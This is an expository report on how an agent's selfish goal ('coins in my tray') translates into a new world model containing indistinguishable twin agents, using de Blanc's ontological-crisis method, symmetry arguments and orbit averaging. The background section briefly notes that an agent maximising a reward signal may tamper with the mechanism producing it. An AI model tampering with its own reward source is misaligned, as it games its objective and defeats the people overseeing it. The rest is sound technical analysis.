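# Averaging a selfish goal over identical agents: translating utility functions into symmetric world models

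## Background: changing world models, and goals that refer to oneself

An agent needs a world model and a utility function to plan its actions. A *world model*, which philosophers and AI researchers also call an ontology, is the set of states, transitions and predicted observations with which the agent represents its environment. A *utility function* assigns a number to each of those states, higher for the states the agent prefers, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If the agent later replaces its world model with a better one that has different states, its utility function is still defined only on the old states. The agent then has no goal it can plan with until someone supplies a rule for translating the function to the new model.

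Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. His example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep some region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent then needs a *translation*, a rule that turns a utility function on the old world model into one on the new. The problem takes a special form when the goal is about the agent itself and the new model contains several agents just like it.

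One way to avoid the problem is to define utility on the agent's inputs alone, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and an agent that maximises the signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

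### Mapping new states back to old ones

De Blanc's own method applies to *finite state models*. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor symbol, which is all the agent observes. A model with n states has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x and a single output matrix A. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state given the current one, and A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The motor and sensor symbols belong to the agent's body, so De Blanc keeps them fixed when the model changes.

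The map he looks for runs backwards, from the new model O₁ to the old model O₀. For each new state j, a stochastic map φ gives a probability distribution over the old states i, in effect a guess at which old state the agent would have taken this one for. The new state then gets the expected utility of that guess:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) · U₀(i)

This is the composition of the old utility function with φ, written U ∘ φ. Everything now depends on the choice of φ, and de Blanc lays down three desiderata for it:

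1. Only the structure of the two models determines φ. The labels on their states are irrelevant.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, so that one is simply the other with its states renamed, φ is an isomorphism: a one-to-one matching of states that preserves every probability.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

The second looks idle, since nobody needs to switch to a renamed copy of the model they already have, and he keeps it as a special case of the third. His ground for the third is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and hence each other. (The first and second can conflict when a model has symmetries.)

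To make "nearly an isomorphism" measurable, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, carry it into the old model with φ, predict the effect of action x there, and carry the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should likewise approximate T₀ˣ. Predictions about the sensors should agree as well, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. He scores each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the two maps with the lowest total. (His printed formula puts an extra map in front of each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The conditions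 in his text are the workable ones.)

De Blanc tried this on one example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc used a simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. In that run, φ mapped the two leftmost cells of the new corridor to the two leftmost cells of the old one, and did the same for the two rightmost cells. It split the middle cell, which has no counterpart, between the second and third old cells with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The right end of the new corridor kept utility 1 and every other cell got 0, which is the answer he had thought most plausible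 beforehand.

That is thin support for a general method, and de Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. He also says that a trip from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds at the ends of the corridor, but a round trip from the new middle cell returns there with a probability of only 0.276. The loss did no harm because the goal gave utility 0 to both old cells that the middle cell might correspond to. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell of the old corridor, the same φ would have given the second cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about one half. So a translation of this kind can produce blended utilities even without twins.

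No symmetry of the corridor moves any cell. Reflecting the corridor isn't a symmetry, because it would also exchange "move left" with "move right" and the signal for one end with the signal for the other, and the method holds those symbols fixed. Only one cell gives the left-end signal, so a symmetry has to leave that cell in place. Each remaining cell is a definite number of rightward moves from it, so those cells stay in place too. Structure alone therefore distinguishes every cell from the others, and "the right end" has an unambiguous counterpart in the new model.

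Later work on translation has mostly dealt with concepts and features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation", a linear map that converts the features of one model into those of another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and prove when one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. The first agent's variable must account for all the dependence between separate parts of the data, and it must be determinable from each part alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be determined from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the chunks give no further information about one another. Such results might well settle what "coin" or "tray" becomes in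 a new model, but the word "my" is harder to translate.

### The object labelled "self"

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2012) argued that people face the same translation problem. Dai starts with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, so the utility function throws an error and the robot crashes.

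Dai suggests that human models resemble the robot's original one. They treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, although physics has no such division. Likewise, the everyday model represents pain as a tag attached to a person, but a list of particle positions has no such tags. People avoid the robot's fate by never fully switching to a physics-based model. They keep the everyday model and their old values, and use physics only where a formula helps with a prediction. Dai thinks this is clever, but doubts that it will keep working in a future where somebody might have a vast number of copies running on different hardware. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no sufficiently principled translation exists, since there was no evolutionary pressure for human values to survive a change of model.

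The post adds an observation about selfishness to the corridor example, without an experiment or formal result. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "SELF" in their model differently from the other objects. An agent whose model consists of particles has no such label, so Dai concludes that it would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish. The proposal assumes that this description fits only one thing.

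A *selfish goal* here is a utility function that refers to the agent as "me" and values what happens to that individual. It need not be greedy or mean. Philosophers call this kind of reference indexical, because what "me" picks out depends on who is using it, and centred worlds are a standard way to handle it. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual marked as "me" (and usually a marked time, which can be left out here). In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) follows the philosopher David Lewis in comparing a possible world to a map, and a centred world to a map with an arrow reading "you are here". Liao also shows that philosophers disagree about what exactly the arrow points to, since a person plus a time is not enough for a time traveller who meets herself. The rest of this report does not depend on such cases.

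The arrow matters because the same thought can be true for one person and false for another in the same world. In *Self-Location and Other-Location*, Ninan describes two people who both believe "I am being attacked by a bear". One is right, while the other faces a man in a bear suit. Desires depend on the arrow too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both favour the same worlds, those in which A leads and B follows, but they want different things for themselves. A function of the map alone cannot express this difference.

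### Two rooms

Suppose an agent believes that it lives alone in a single room, where coins drop into a tray. Its goal is "coins in my tray". In this old model, an outcome is the number n of coins in the tray, and its utility is n. Removing the word "my" would not change the goal, because the model contains no other agents or trays.

Then the agent adopts a better model, with two rooms, B and C. Each has a tray and an occupant, and the occupants are indistinguishable. They have the same controls, receive the same kinds of signal and follow the same procedure, and anything that can happen in one room is equally likely to happen in the other. An outcome is now a pair (b, c), with b coins in room B and c coins in room C. The swap exchanges the rooms and everything in them, so it sends (b, c) to (c, b).

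| Outcome (b, c) | "Coins in my tray" if I am in B | "Coins in my tray" if I am in C | Outcome after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The swap is a *symmetry*, or automorphism, of the new model, meaning that it rearranges the states without changing the transitions or predictions. Unlike in the mirrored corridor, no relabelling of controls or signals spoils the symmetry, because the swap turns pressing a button in B into pressing the same button in C. Two agents in a world model are *twins* if a symmetry of the model maps one to the other. The *orbit* of an item is the set of everything the symmetries can turn it into. The orbit of either occupant is therefore the pair of them, the orbit of the outcome (3, 0) consists of (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the orbit of (1, 1) contains only (1,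 1).

These notions are standard in research on systems of several agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines a symmetry as a one-to-one rearrangement of agents, states, actions and observations that preserves all the model's probabilities and its rewards. In one of its examples, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine form an orbit, so players who share no labels for the levers have no way of agreeing on one of them, and if both choose among the nine at random they match one time in nine. The tenth lever is alone in its orbit, so both players can find it. For the two rooms, the definition has to omit the condition that a symmetry preserves rewards, because the translation still has to determine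 what the new model's occupants should count as a reward.

Twins can be in different situations at a given moment. In the outcome (3, 0), one occupant has three coins and the other has none. The symmetry is a property of the whole model, which treats (3, 0) and (0, 3) alike. Wang and Lawry (2026) use the same idea to classify agents in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assign two agents to the same "structural type" when a symmetry maps one onto the other, regardless of the agents' policies or the system's initial state.

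Twins are also harder to tell apart than Lewis's two gods, the best-known pair in the literature on self-location. Those gods know everything about their world except which of them they are. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. A god who wished to favour the manna-thrower could write that description into his goal, even without knowing whether it fits him. The occupants of rooms B and C have no such description available, because anything the structure of the model makes true of one, it makes true of the other. Only their labels differ, and de Blanc's first desideratum makes labels irrelevant.

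In the two-room model, the agent's old goal, "coins in my tray", becomes b if the agent is in B and c if it is in C. The map φ must send the outcome (3, 0) to a state of the old one-room model, but that might be the state with three coins or the state with none, so his recipe has no obvious way to proceed. One proposal is to take the mean of b and c.

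## Checking whether the translated goal must treat twins alike

Taking the mean would treat the two occupants alike. The translated goal has to treat them alike only if three premises hold:

1. Structure only: the rule that produces the new utility function may use the old model, the old goal and the structure of the new model, but it ignores the names of the new model's states.
2. Uncentred outcomes: the rule returns one utility function, which takes a pair (b, c) and gives a number. The pair carries no mark showing who "me" is.
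3. Symmetry: the swap is a symmetry of the new model.

Together they imply that the new utility function U is *invariant* under the swap, meaning that U(b, c) = U(c, b) for every outcome.

To prove this, let f be the function the rule produces on the new model's states, with the old model and old goal held fixed. This function can be U itself or de Blanc's map φ. Let p be a relabelling that renames each state s to p(s). By the structure-only premise, names don't affect what a state gets, so on the relabelled model the rule assigns to p(s) whatever f assigned to s. Its output there is f ∘ p⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling and then applies f. If p is a symmetry, the relabelled model has exactly the same transitions and predictions under the same names as before. The rule therefore has the same input, and because it returns only one function for each input, it must return f again. So f = f ∘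 p⁻¹, and for the swap this gives f(b, c) = f(c, b).

The goal "coins in room B" fails this condition because it assigns 3 to (3, 0) and 0 to (0, 3). "Coins in room C" fails the same way.

The same proof works for things other than goals. Engineers build equivariant neural networks so that, for instance, rotating a molecule in the input rotates the output to match. Xie and Smidt (2024) state as a lemma in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* that the output of such a network has at least the symmetry of its input. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) call this result Curie's principle in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, and study how much extra symmetry the output can have. For translation, the input is the new model and the output is the utility function. The output can have more symmetry than the input. For example, a rule that gives every outcome utility 0 satisfies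 all three premises.

Xie and Smidt give an example of why averages call for caution. The energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1 has two lowest points, at x = 1 and x = −1. A network that treats left and right alike cannot output either of them, so it must return 0, the only number that reflection leaves unchanged. This is the average of the two correct answers, but it is a bad answer because the energy there is 1, the highest value between the two minima. Translated goals are less constrained. The mean of b and c is invariant under the swap, but so are their sum and many other functions, so the three premises rule out favouring one twin without determining which of these functions to use.

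The structure-only premise has a precedent in game theory. Treutlein and colleagues point to Harsanyi and Selten, whose method for choosing among a game's equilibria gives matching answers for games that differ only in their labels. They also mention the best-known objection, that names can carry information. Two friends who have lost each other in New York might both go to the same famous place, although nothing in the abstract structure of their problem singles it out. If an agent's programmers wrote "B" beside the room they had in mind, that label would also carry information, but the premise requires the agent to ignore it.

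### Two of de Blanc's desiderata conflict

De Blanc wanted the models' structure alone to determine φ, and he wanted φ to be an isomorphism whenever the two models are isomorphic. No map can meet both conditions if the models have a symmetry that moves at least one state.

In one example, the old model has two states, s and t. No action changes the state, and both states produce the same sensor symbol. The new model is a copy with states s′ and t′. Exchanging s′ and t′ is a symmetry of the copy, so by the proof above a structure-only φ gives them the same image. Such a φ cannot be an isomorphism, because an isomorphism is one-to-one. More generally, if a symmetry p moves a state s, then s and p⁻¹(s) are different states, but a structure-only φ must give them the same image, so it cannot be an isomorphism.

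Swapping s and t is also a symmetry of the old model, so structure alone allows only one map, which sends each new state to s or t with probability one half each. A goal that gave 1 to s and 0 to t then gives one half to every new state, so the agent no longer prefers any state to another.

De Blanc's scoring formula favours the isomorphism over the even mixture. Either one-to-one matching reduces every mismatch to zero. With one action, the even mixture has a total mismatch of 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, because it predicts that a permanent state will turn into the other one half the time. Although the score doesn't depend on how the states are labelled, a hill-climbing program would settle on one of the two matchings, and its starting point would determine which.

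Treutlein and colleagues found a gap of this kind in other-play, a training method for players who share no labels. The method's objective can have several best policies that are incompatible with one another, so the players need a further rule for breaking ties. They proved that adding such a rule solves the formal problem, but argued that arbitrary tie-breaking was what the research had set out to avoid. Xie and Smidt describe an alternative, returning the whole set of answers. Reflection swaps 1 and −1, for example, but leaves the set {1, −1} unchanged. A translation rule could likewise return a set of goals, one favouring each twin. The conclusion would then not apply, because it assumes that the rule returns one function, but the agent would still need a single goal to plan with.

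Weakening the isomorphism desideratum seems the better fix. De Blanc included it because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. That is a good reason to match the pair s′ and t′ with the pair s and t, but it doesn't favor either way of matching the individual members.

### What counts as a symmetry

Any model can be relabelled without changing what it describes. If the cells of the five-cell corridor are numbered from right to left instead of left to right, the matrices look different but describe the same corridor, and the goal of standing at the right end moves from cell 5 to cell 1. The structure-only premise requires only that goals carry over in this way, so by itself it rules out no goal that the agent can state in terms of structure. Suppose that room B had a faster coin dispenser than room C. If the names were exchanged, the faster dispenser would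 be in the room now called C, and a goal that favoured the room with the faster dispenser would now favour C.

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the description of the model unchanged. The swap is a symmetry because neither room has a distinguishing feature, such as a dispenser. A symmetry can still change a particular outcome, as when the swap turns (3, 0) into (0, 3). Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish the rotations that act on a whole space of physical shapes from the few that leave a given shape looking the same. The proof requires only that the whole model be symmetric, because if each outcome also had to be symmetric, it would only show trivial equalities such as U(1, 1) = U(1, 1).

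(3, 0) and (0, 3) are different situations, not one situation under two names. Suppose that a pipe lets coins move between the rooms. Three coins might go from B to C, or they might leave B and come back, and a model that merged (3, 0) with (0, 3) could not tell these apart. Equal utility would be trivial if the two states were the same, but invariance assigns it to states that differ, so it needs an argument.

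Starting conditions can also break a symmetry. Treutlein and colleagues count a rearrangement as a symmetry only if it preserves the probabilities of the initial states, whereas de Blanc's finite state models have no initial state. If the agent's model includes the fact that room B began with three coins and room C with none, then "the occupant of the room that began with three coins" describes exactly one individual, and a structure-only rule can use that description. The two-room model should therefore start with two empty trays or have no specified starting state.

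### The sensors decide the matter

De Blanc's models have a single stream of sensor symbols, which is in effect the agent's camera. The camera's location in the new model determines whether the swap is a symmetry.

In a small version of the two-room example, each tray holds at most one coin. At every step, a machine empties both trays, then independently drops a new coin into each with probability one half. The agent has one action, which has no effect. The old model has two states, "coin" with utility 1 and "no coin" with utility 0, and the camera shows which one holds. The new model has four states.

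Suppose first that the new model puts the agent's camera in room B. The model predicts a picture of a coin in state (1, 0) and of an empty tray in state (0, 1). Swapping the states exchanges these predictions, so the swap is not a symmetry. The map φ sends (1, 0) to "coin" and (0, 1) to "no coin", and the translated goal is to have coins in room B. The agent stays selfish because the predictions about its camera determine what "my tray" refers to.

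If the model doesn't specify which room the camera is in, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each predict a picture of a coin with probability 1/2, and the swap is a symmetry. The map φ must reproduce this prediction using the old model, in which "coin" always produces a picture of a coin. So φ maps (1, 0) to "coin" and "no coin" with probability 1/2 each, which gives a utility of 1/2.

| State (b, c) | Utility if the camera is in room B | Utility if the camera's room is open |
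|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The last column is (b + c)/2. De Blanc's method has arrived at the mean without any special rule for twins.

It does so only because the random refilling makes the transitions useless for telling states apart. If coins stay where they fall, a map also scores better for keeping (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate. For example, when the new model has just those two states, the old model also has two, and all four are permanent, the best map that treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike has a total mismatch of 4.16. A map that sends (1, 0) to "coin" with probability 5/6 and (0, 1) to "coin" with probability 1/6 has a mismatch of only 2.70. Its mirror image has the same mismatch, so which room the program favours would again depend on where its search began. Anyone who wants invariance from this method has to impose it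 separately.

The model could also record the camera's room as part of the state. The swap then moves the camera too, sending "(1, 0), camera in B" to "(0, 1), camera in C". The model predicts a picture of a coin in both states, so the swap is a symmetry again. Yet the goal "coins in the room with my camera" assigns 1 to both states and is as selfish as the original.

### Invariance and equivariance

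A selfish goal can survive that last case because the states are now centred, meaning they include a mark showing where "me" is, and the symmetry moves the mark. A goal is *equivariant* if its value stays the same when the symmetry moves both the outcome and the agent the goal refers to, and invariant if its value stays the same when only the outcome moves. Applying the swap to the outcome (3, 0), with "me" in room B, shows the difference.

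| What the swap moves | Outcome | "Me" | Coins in my tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0) | B | 3 |
| The outcome only | (0, 3) | B | 0 |
| "Me" only | (3, 0) | C | 0 |
| Both | (0, 3) | C | 3 |

"Coins in my tray" is equivariant but not invariant. It treats the two occupants symmetrically, since each looks after themselves, so neither the structure-only premise nor the symmetry of the model excludes it. The uncentred premise excludes it by restricting the goal to what Lewis's two gods know, which does not include who "me" is.

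The uncentred premise is therefore the one to argue about. In its favour, de Blanc and most engineers define a utility function on the states of a model, and the states of the two-room model are pairs of numbers. An engineer who stores the goal in that format has accepted the premise, perhaps without noticing. The objection is that requiring uncentred outcomes rules out in advance any exact translation of desires that depend on who "me" is.

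### McFadzean's theorem

In *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, which he wrote with the language model ChatGPT 5.2, David McFadzean (2025) argues that selfish goals fail even without a premise of this sort, because they are incoherent. He presents this as a claim about meaning, not a moral one. He calls a rearrangement π of the entities in a model *model-preserving* if the resulting model is isomorphic to the original and makes the same predictions about everything non-indexical. A valuation V is *representation-invariant* if V(h) = V(π·h) for every history h and every such π. He postulates that a coherent agent must not value two descriptions differently merely because of a model-preserving relabelling.

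According to the theorem, if two entities, a and b, share all their non-indexical properties and exchanging them preserves the model, then a valuation that privileges whichever of them "me" refers to is not representation-invariant. For the proof, suppose "me" refers to a. The valuation is high for a history in which a gets the privileged thing and b does not. Exchanging a and b in that history gives the privileged thing to b instead, but "me" still refers to a, so the valuation is low.

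In the two rooms, this is the step from the first row of the last table to the second, where the outcome moves and "me" stays in room B. Whether that is legitimate depends on what the exchange represents. If it relabels one situation, everything that uses the labels has to change with them, including the rule that "me" refers to a. The right comparison is then with the bottom row, where the value is still 3. If the exchange really moves the coins to the other room, "me" should stay in room B. But then a selfish agent cares which history is real, because it has three coins in one and none in the other. The postulate about relabelled descriptions doesn't cover this case.

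McFadzean also gives an informal version, in which exactly one of two copies survives. The history has value 1 if "this agent" means the survivor and 0 if it means the other copy, although no physical fact has changed. This is the row in which only "me" moves. The observation is correct, but the two people in the bear example illustrate the same thing, and neither of them is incoherent.

He compares "me" to a choice of coordinates, and no physical law may depend on that choice. But a physicist who changes coordinates rewrites every quantity in the new ones. A law would fail a test that converted the positions but not the velocities.

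A text dated one day later moves both things. McFadzean (2025), in *Kernel Formal Properties*, lists conditions for the part of an agent that assigns values, and one of them reads

V(a | M, I, K) = V(a | π(M), π(I), K)

where a is now an action, M the model, I the interpretation that gives the terms of the goal their referents, and K a set of fixed constraints. Because π acts on I as well as on M, this is equivariance, and "coins in my tray" satisfies it. McFadzean nevertheless labels the condition "Anti-Indexicality". The accompanying test swaps "me" and "other" and requires the valuation to stay the same, which the selfish goal fails. He also bars the agent from using a pointer to itself as a privileged basic term. That ban excludes selfish goals, but he stipulates it and does not derive it from the formula.

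So the theorem holds for valuations that take an uncentred history as input, where it restates the proof at the start of this section. It does not show that an agent with a centred goal would be incoherent.

McFadzean rightly states that even if the result did rule out selfish goals, it would not imply any aggregation rule or equal concern for everyone. *From Parfit to Invariance*, which introduces the argument, gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips and has no favourites among its copies and no interest in their welfare. He is less convincing when he concludes that choosing the referent of "me" by lot makes an agent no more coherent. If the lot is fair, the expected number of coins in "my" tray is (b + c)/2, and that valuation passes his own test.

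### A checklist and a swap test

An agent's translated goal has to treat two agents in the new model alike if all of these conditions hold:

- The translation ignores names, and ignores any record of how the agent came to have the model.
- The utility function takes outcomes in which nobody is marked as "me".
- The translation returns one function and does not break ties by chance.
- Some rearrangement exchanges the two agents and preserves the transitions, including what each agent's controls do.
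- The same rearrangement preserves the predicted observations, so the model doesn't place the agent's own camera with one of the two.
- It preserves the starting conditions, if the model has any.

When a condition fails, the selfish goal may have an exact counterpart in the new model, and the failure usually suggests what it is. For example, if the camera's position is known, the goal can refer to "the tray in front of this camera". Defenders of selfish goals have proposed other distinguishing marks, such as causal continuity with the earlier agent. McFadzean (2025) rejects several of these in *Against the Recovery of Egoism*.

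There is a quicker check for a utility function that is already written out. It comes from a 2014 LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post by a user called Beluga. In the post, a coin toss determines who is created in two indistinguishable cells, B and C. Heads creates one person, in one of the cells, and tails creates a person in each. In the comments, a user called lackofcheese wrote out eight possible goals for the occupant of cell B, to work out how much an occupant with each goal would pay for a bet, and noted which goals stay the same when B and C trade places. Below, b and c are the dollars in cells B and C, and o(B) is 1 if cell B has an occupant and 0 if it is empty.

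| Goal | Formula | With B and C exchanged | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | b + c | c + b | Yes |
| Average | (b + c) / (o(B) + o(C)) | (c + b) / (o(C) + o(B)) | Yes |
| Selfish | b | c | No |
| Total, only if I exist | o(B) · (b + c) | o(C) · (c + b) | No |
| Average, only if I exist | o(B) · (b + c) / (o(B) + o(C)) | o(C) · (c + b) / (o(C) + o(B)) | No |
| Others' loss | −c | −b | No |
| My gain and others' loss | b − c | c − b | No |
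| My gain and others' loss, only if I exist | o(B) · (b − c) | o(C) · (c − b) | No |

Only the total and the average pass. The two goals that add "only if I exist" to them fail because a cell can be empty. In the two-room model, these two goals also pass, because both rooms always have an occupant. This means o(B) and o(C) are always 1, so the two goals are the same as the plain total and average.

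Beluga, playing devil's advocate, objected to the formula for the selfish goal, arguing that a selfish person in cell B does not care about cell B and cares about the money there only "if that person is me". This is again the difference between invariance and equivariance. The formula b already defines "me" as the occupant of B, so exchanging the cells moves the money without moving "me". The test is fair if the goal has to be a function of b and c, but not if it may depend on who is asking.

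Even where the check is fair, it detects only favouritism. The goal |b − c|, the difference between the two trays, passes, as the total does, although an agent with that goal would be just as pleased to see all the coins land in the other room as in its own.

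## Computing the averaged goal

Averaging turns any goal into an invariant one. The symmetries of a model form a *group*: performing one after another gives a further symmetry, each has an inverse that undoes it, and leaving everything in place counts as a symmetry too. Let G be this group and |G| the number of symmetries in it, which is two for the two rooms and, for now, finite. If a goal u gives each outcome x the utility u(x), the averaged goal is

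(Ru)(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ u(gx)

where the sum runs over every symmetry g in G. To evaluate it, apply each symmetry to the outcome, look up the utility of each result, and take the mean. Mathematicians call R the *Reynolds operator*. Maithani (2024), in *Splitting the difference*, applies it to polynomials, but it works for any numerical function of the outcomes.

The averaged goal Ru is always invariant. For any symmetry h, (Ru)(hx) is the mean of the terms u(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh runs through the same elements in a different order, so the mean equals (Ru)(x). If u is already invariant, every term equals u(x), so averaging does not change it.

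### From symmetries to twins

The formula averages over a model's symmetries, which can far outnumber the twins. Ten interchangeable rooms with one occupant each give ten twins but 3,628,800 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging the rooms. For a selfish goal, the average still reduces to a plain mean over the twins.

Let s(i, x) be the selfish utility of agent i in outcome x, such as the number of coins in i's tray. A selfish goal is equivariant, so s(gi, gx) = s(i, x), and therefore s(i, gx) = s(g⁻¹i, x). Each term s(i, gx) in the sum is thus the utility of one of i's twins in the original outcome x. We then only need to count how often each twin appears.

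The *stabiliser* of i is the set of symmetries that leave i in place. Suppose that h carries i to j. Applying any member of the stabiliser and then h also carries i to j. Conversely, if k carries i to j, then k followed by h⁻¹ brings i back to its place, so k is a member of the stabiliser followed by h. The number of symmetries that carry i to j is therefore the size of the stabiliser, whichever twin j is. This is the orbit-stabiliser theorem, |G| = |orbit| × |stabiliser|. Every twin appears equally often in the sum, and the averaged goal is

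(1/|orbit|) · Σ s(j, x)

with j running over the orbit of i. Someone who wants to compute it has to start from a particular function, such as "coins in room B", but starting from "coins in room C" gives the same answer.

In the two rooms, the symmetries are the swap and doing nothing. The swap turns b into c and doing nothing leaves b unchanged, so the mean is (b + c)/2.

Three rooms, B, C and D, form a ring, and a belt carries coins from B to C, from C to D and from D back to B. The belt's direction rules out reflections, so only the three rotations are symmetries. They turn the goal b into b, c and d, whose mean is (b + c + d)/3. Without the belt, all six rearrangements of the rooms would be symmetries. Each of b, c and d would appear twice among the six terms, so the mean would be the same.

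Finally, suppose there are four rooms. B and C have slow coin dispensers, and D and E have fast ones. The symmetries can swap B with C, swap D with E, do both or do neither, so there are two orbits. For an agent with a slow dispenser, the terms are c, b, c and b, which average to (b + c)/2. The trays in D and E don't appear in this average, so the agent is indifferent to them, even if the occupants of those rooms follow the same procedure. If the agent doesn't know whether its dispenser is slow or fast, the formula doesn't determine its goal, because any weighted mixture of (b + c)/2 and (d + e)/2 is invariant. The agent needs another source for the weights.

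Orbit averaging also lacks a property de Blanc hoped for, that small differences between models would have small effects on the translation. If C's dispenser were faster than B's by one coin in a million, the swap would not be a symmetry, and the goal of B's occupant would jump from (b + c)/2 to b.

### Other invariant goals

The mean and the sum are invariant, and so are the larger of the two coin counts, the smaller count, their product, and the yes-or-no goal that at least one twin gets a coin.

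| Outcome (b, c) | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Product | At least one coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These goals lead to different choices. An agent that maximises the mean is indifferent between (3, 0) and (2, 1). The maximum is higher for (3, 0), while the minimum and the product are higher for (2, 1). An agent that only wants at least one twin to get a coin has no reason to collect a second.

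When both trays hold n coins, "coins in my tray" is n whichever agent "me" refers to, so the translated goal should plausibly give n too. The product gives n² and the yes-or-no goal gives 1, so both fail as translations. The mean, the maximum and the minimum all meet the requirement.

Engineers who build symmetric models also have many ways to make a function invariant. A *projection* onto the invariant functions is a rule that turns every function into an invariant one and leaves already invariant functions unchanged. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) describes the choice of projection as "far from being unique".

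### What singles out the mean

Three conditions together leave only the mean. Let A be a rule that turns goals into goals, and require that:

- A is *linear*, so that A(pu + qv) = p·A(u) + q·A(v) for any goals u and v and any numbers p and q.
- A gives the same result for u and for u(g·), the goal that first applies the symmetry g and then u.
- A leaves every invariant goal unchanged.

In the two-room case, the swap turns the goal b into the goal c, so A(b) = A(c). The swap leaves b + c unchanged, so A(b + c) = b + c. By linearity, A(b) + A(c) = b + c, so A(b) = (b + c)/2.

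The general proof computes A(Ru), the translation of the averaged goal, in two ways. Ru is invariant, so A(Ru) = Ru. Ru is also the mean of the goals u(g·), and A is linear, so A(Ru) is the mean of their translations, which all equal A(u). Therefore A(u) = Ru.

Maithani uses the two-variable version to show that such a rule sometimes doesn't exist. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, A(b) + A(b) is 0 but b + c is not, so the conditions contradict each other. This problem doesn't arise for utilities, because they are ordinary numbers, which we can always divide by the number of twins.

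All three conditions are necessary. A rule that takes the largest of the values u(gx) treats b and c alike and preserves invariant goals, but it isn't linear. It turns b and c each into max(b, c), and the two results add up to more than b + c unless the trays are equal. A rule that sorts the trays before applying the goal, so that the fuller tray always counts as B's, is linear and preserves invariant goals. But it turns b into the maximum and c into the minimum, so the result depends on which room the programmer wrote down. Adding up the versions of a goal instead of averaging them is linear and treats b and c alike, but it doubles every invariant goal.

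The condition about u(g·) follows from the structure-only premise, since b and c differ only in the name of a room. Preserving invariant goals is reasonable because they already meet the requirement. Linearity is therefore the condition that most needs a defence.

One reason to average is that Ru is the invariant function with the smallest mean squared distance from u, if an outcome and its mirror image are equally likely. For instance, the goal b takes the values 3 and 0 on (3, 0) and (0, 3). An invariant goal must give both outcomes the same value v, and (3 − v)² + (0 − v)² is smallest at v = 1.5. For the same reason, according to *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), averaging a trained model's predictions in this way never increases their expected error, provided the data and the quantity to predict are symmetric.

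This justification for averaging transfers poorly to goals. Squaring the distances picks out the mean. With absolute distances, |3 − v| + |0 − v| is 3 for every v from 0 to 3, so the maximum and the minimum do just as well as the mean. The guarantee about errors also assumes that the correct answer is symmetric, but the agent's original goal was selfish and therefore not symmetric.

### Linearity and lotteries

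Linearity looks natural if one treats "I am in B" and "I am in C" as the two results of a fair lottery. The value of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of the values of its results, here b/2 + c/2. *Symmetric measures via moments* likewise compares orbit averaging with conditional expectation. Someone who knows that the outcome is equally likely to be (3, 0) or (0, 3) expects 1.5 coins in room B.

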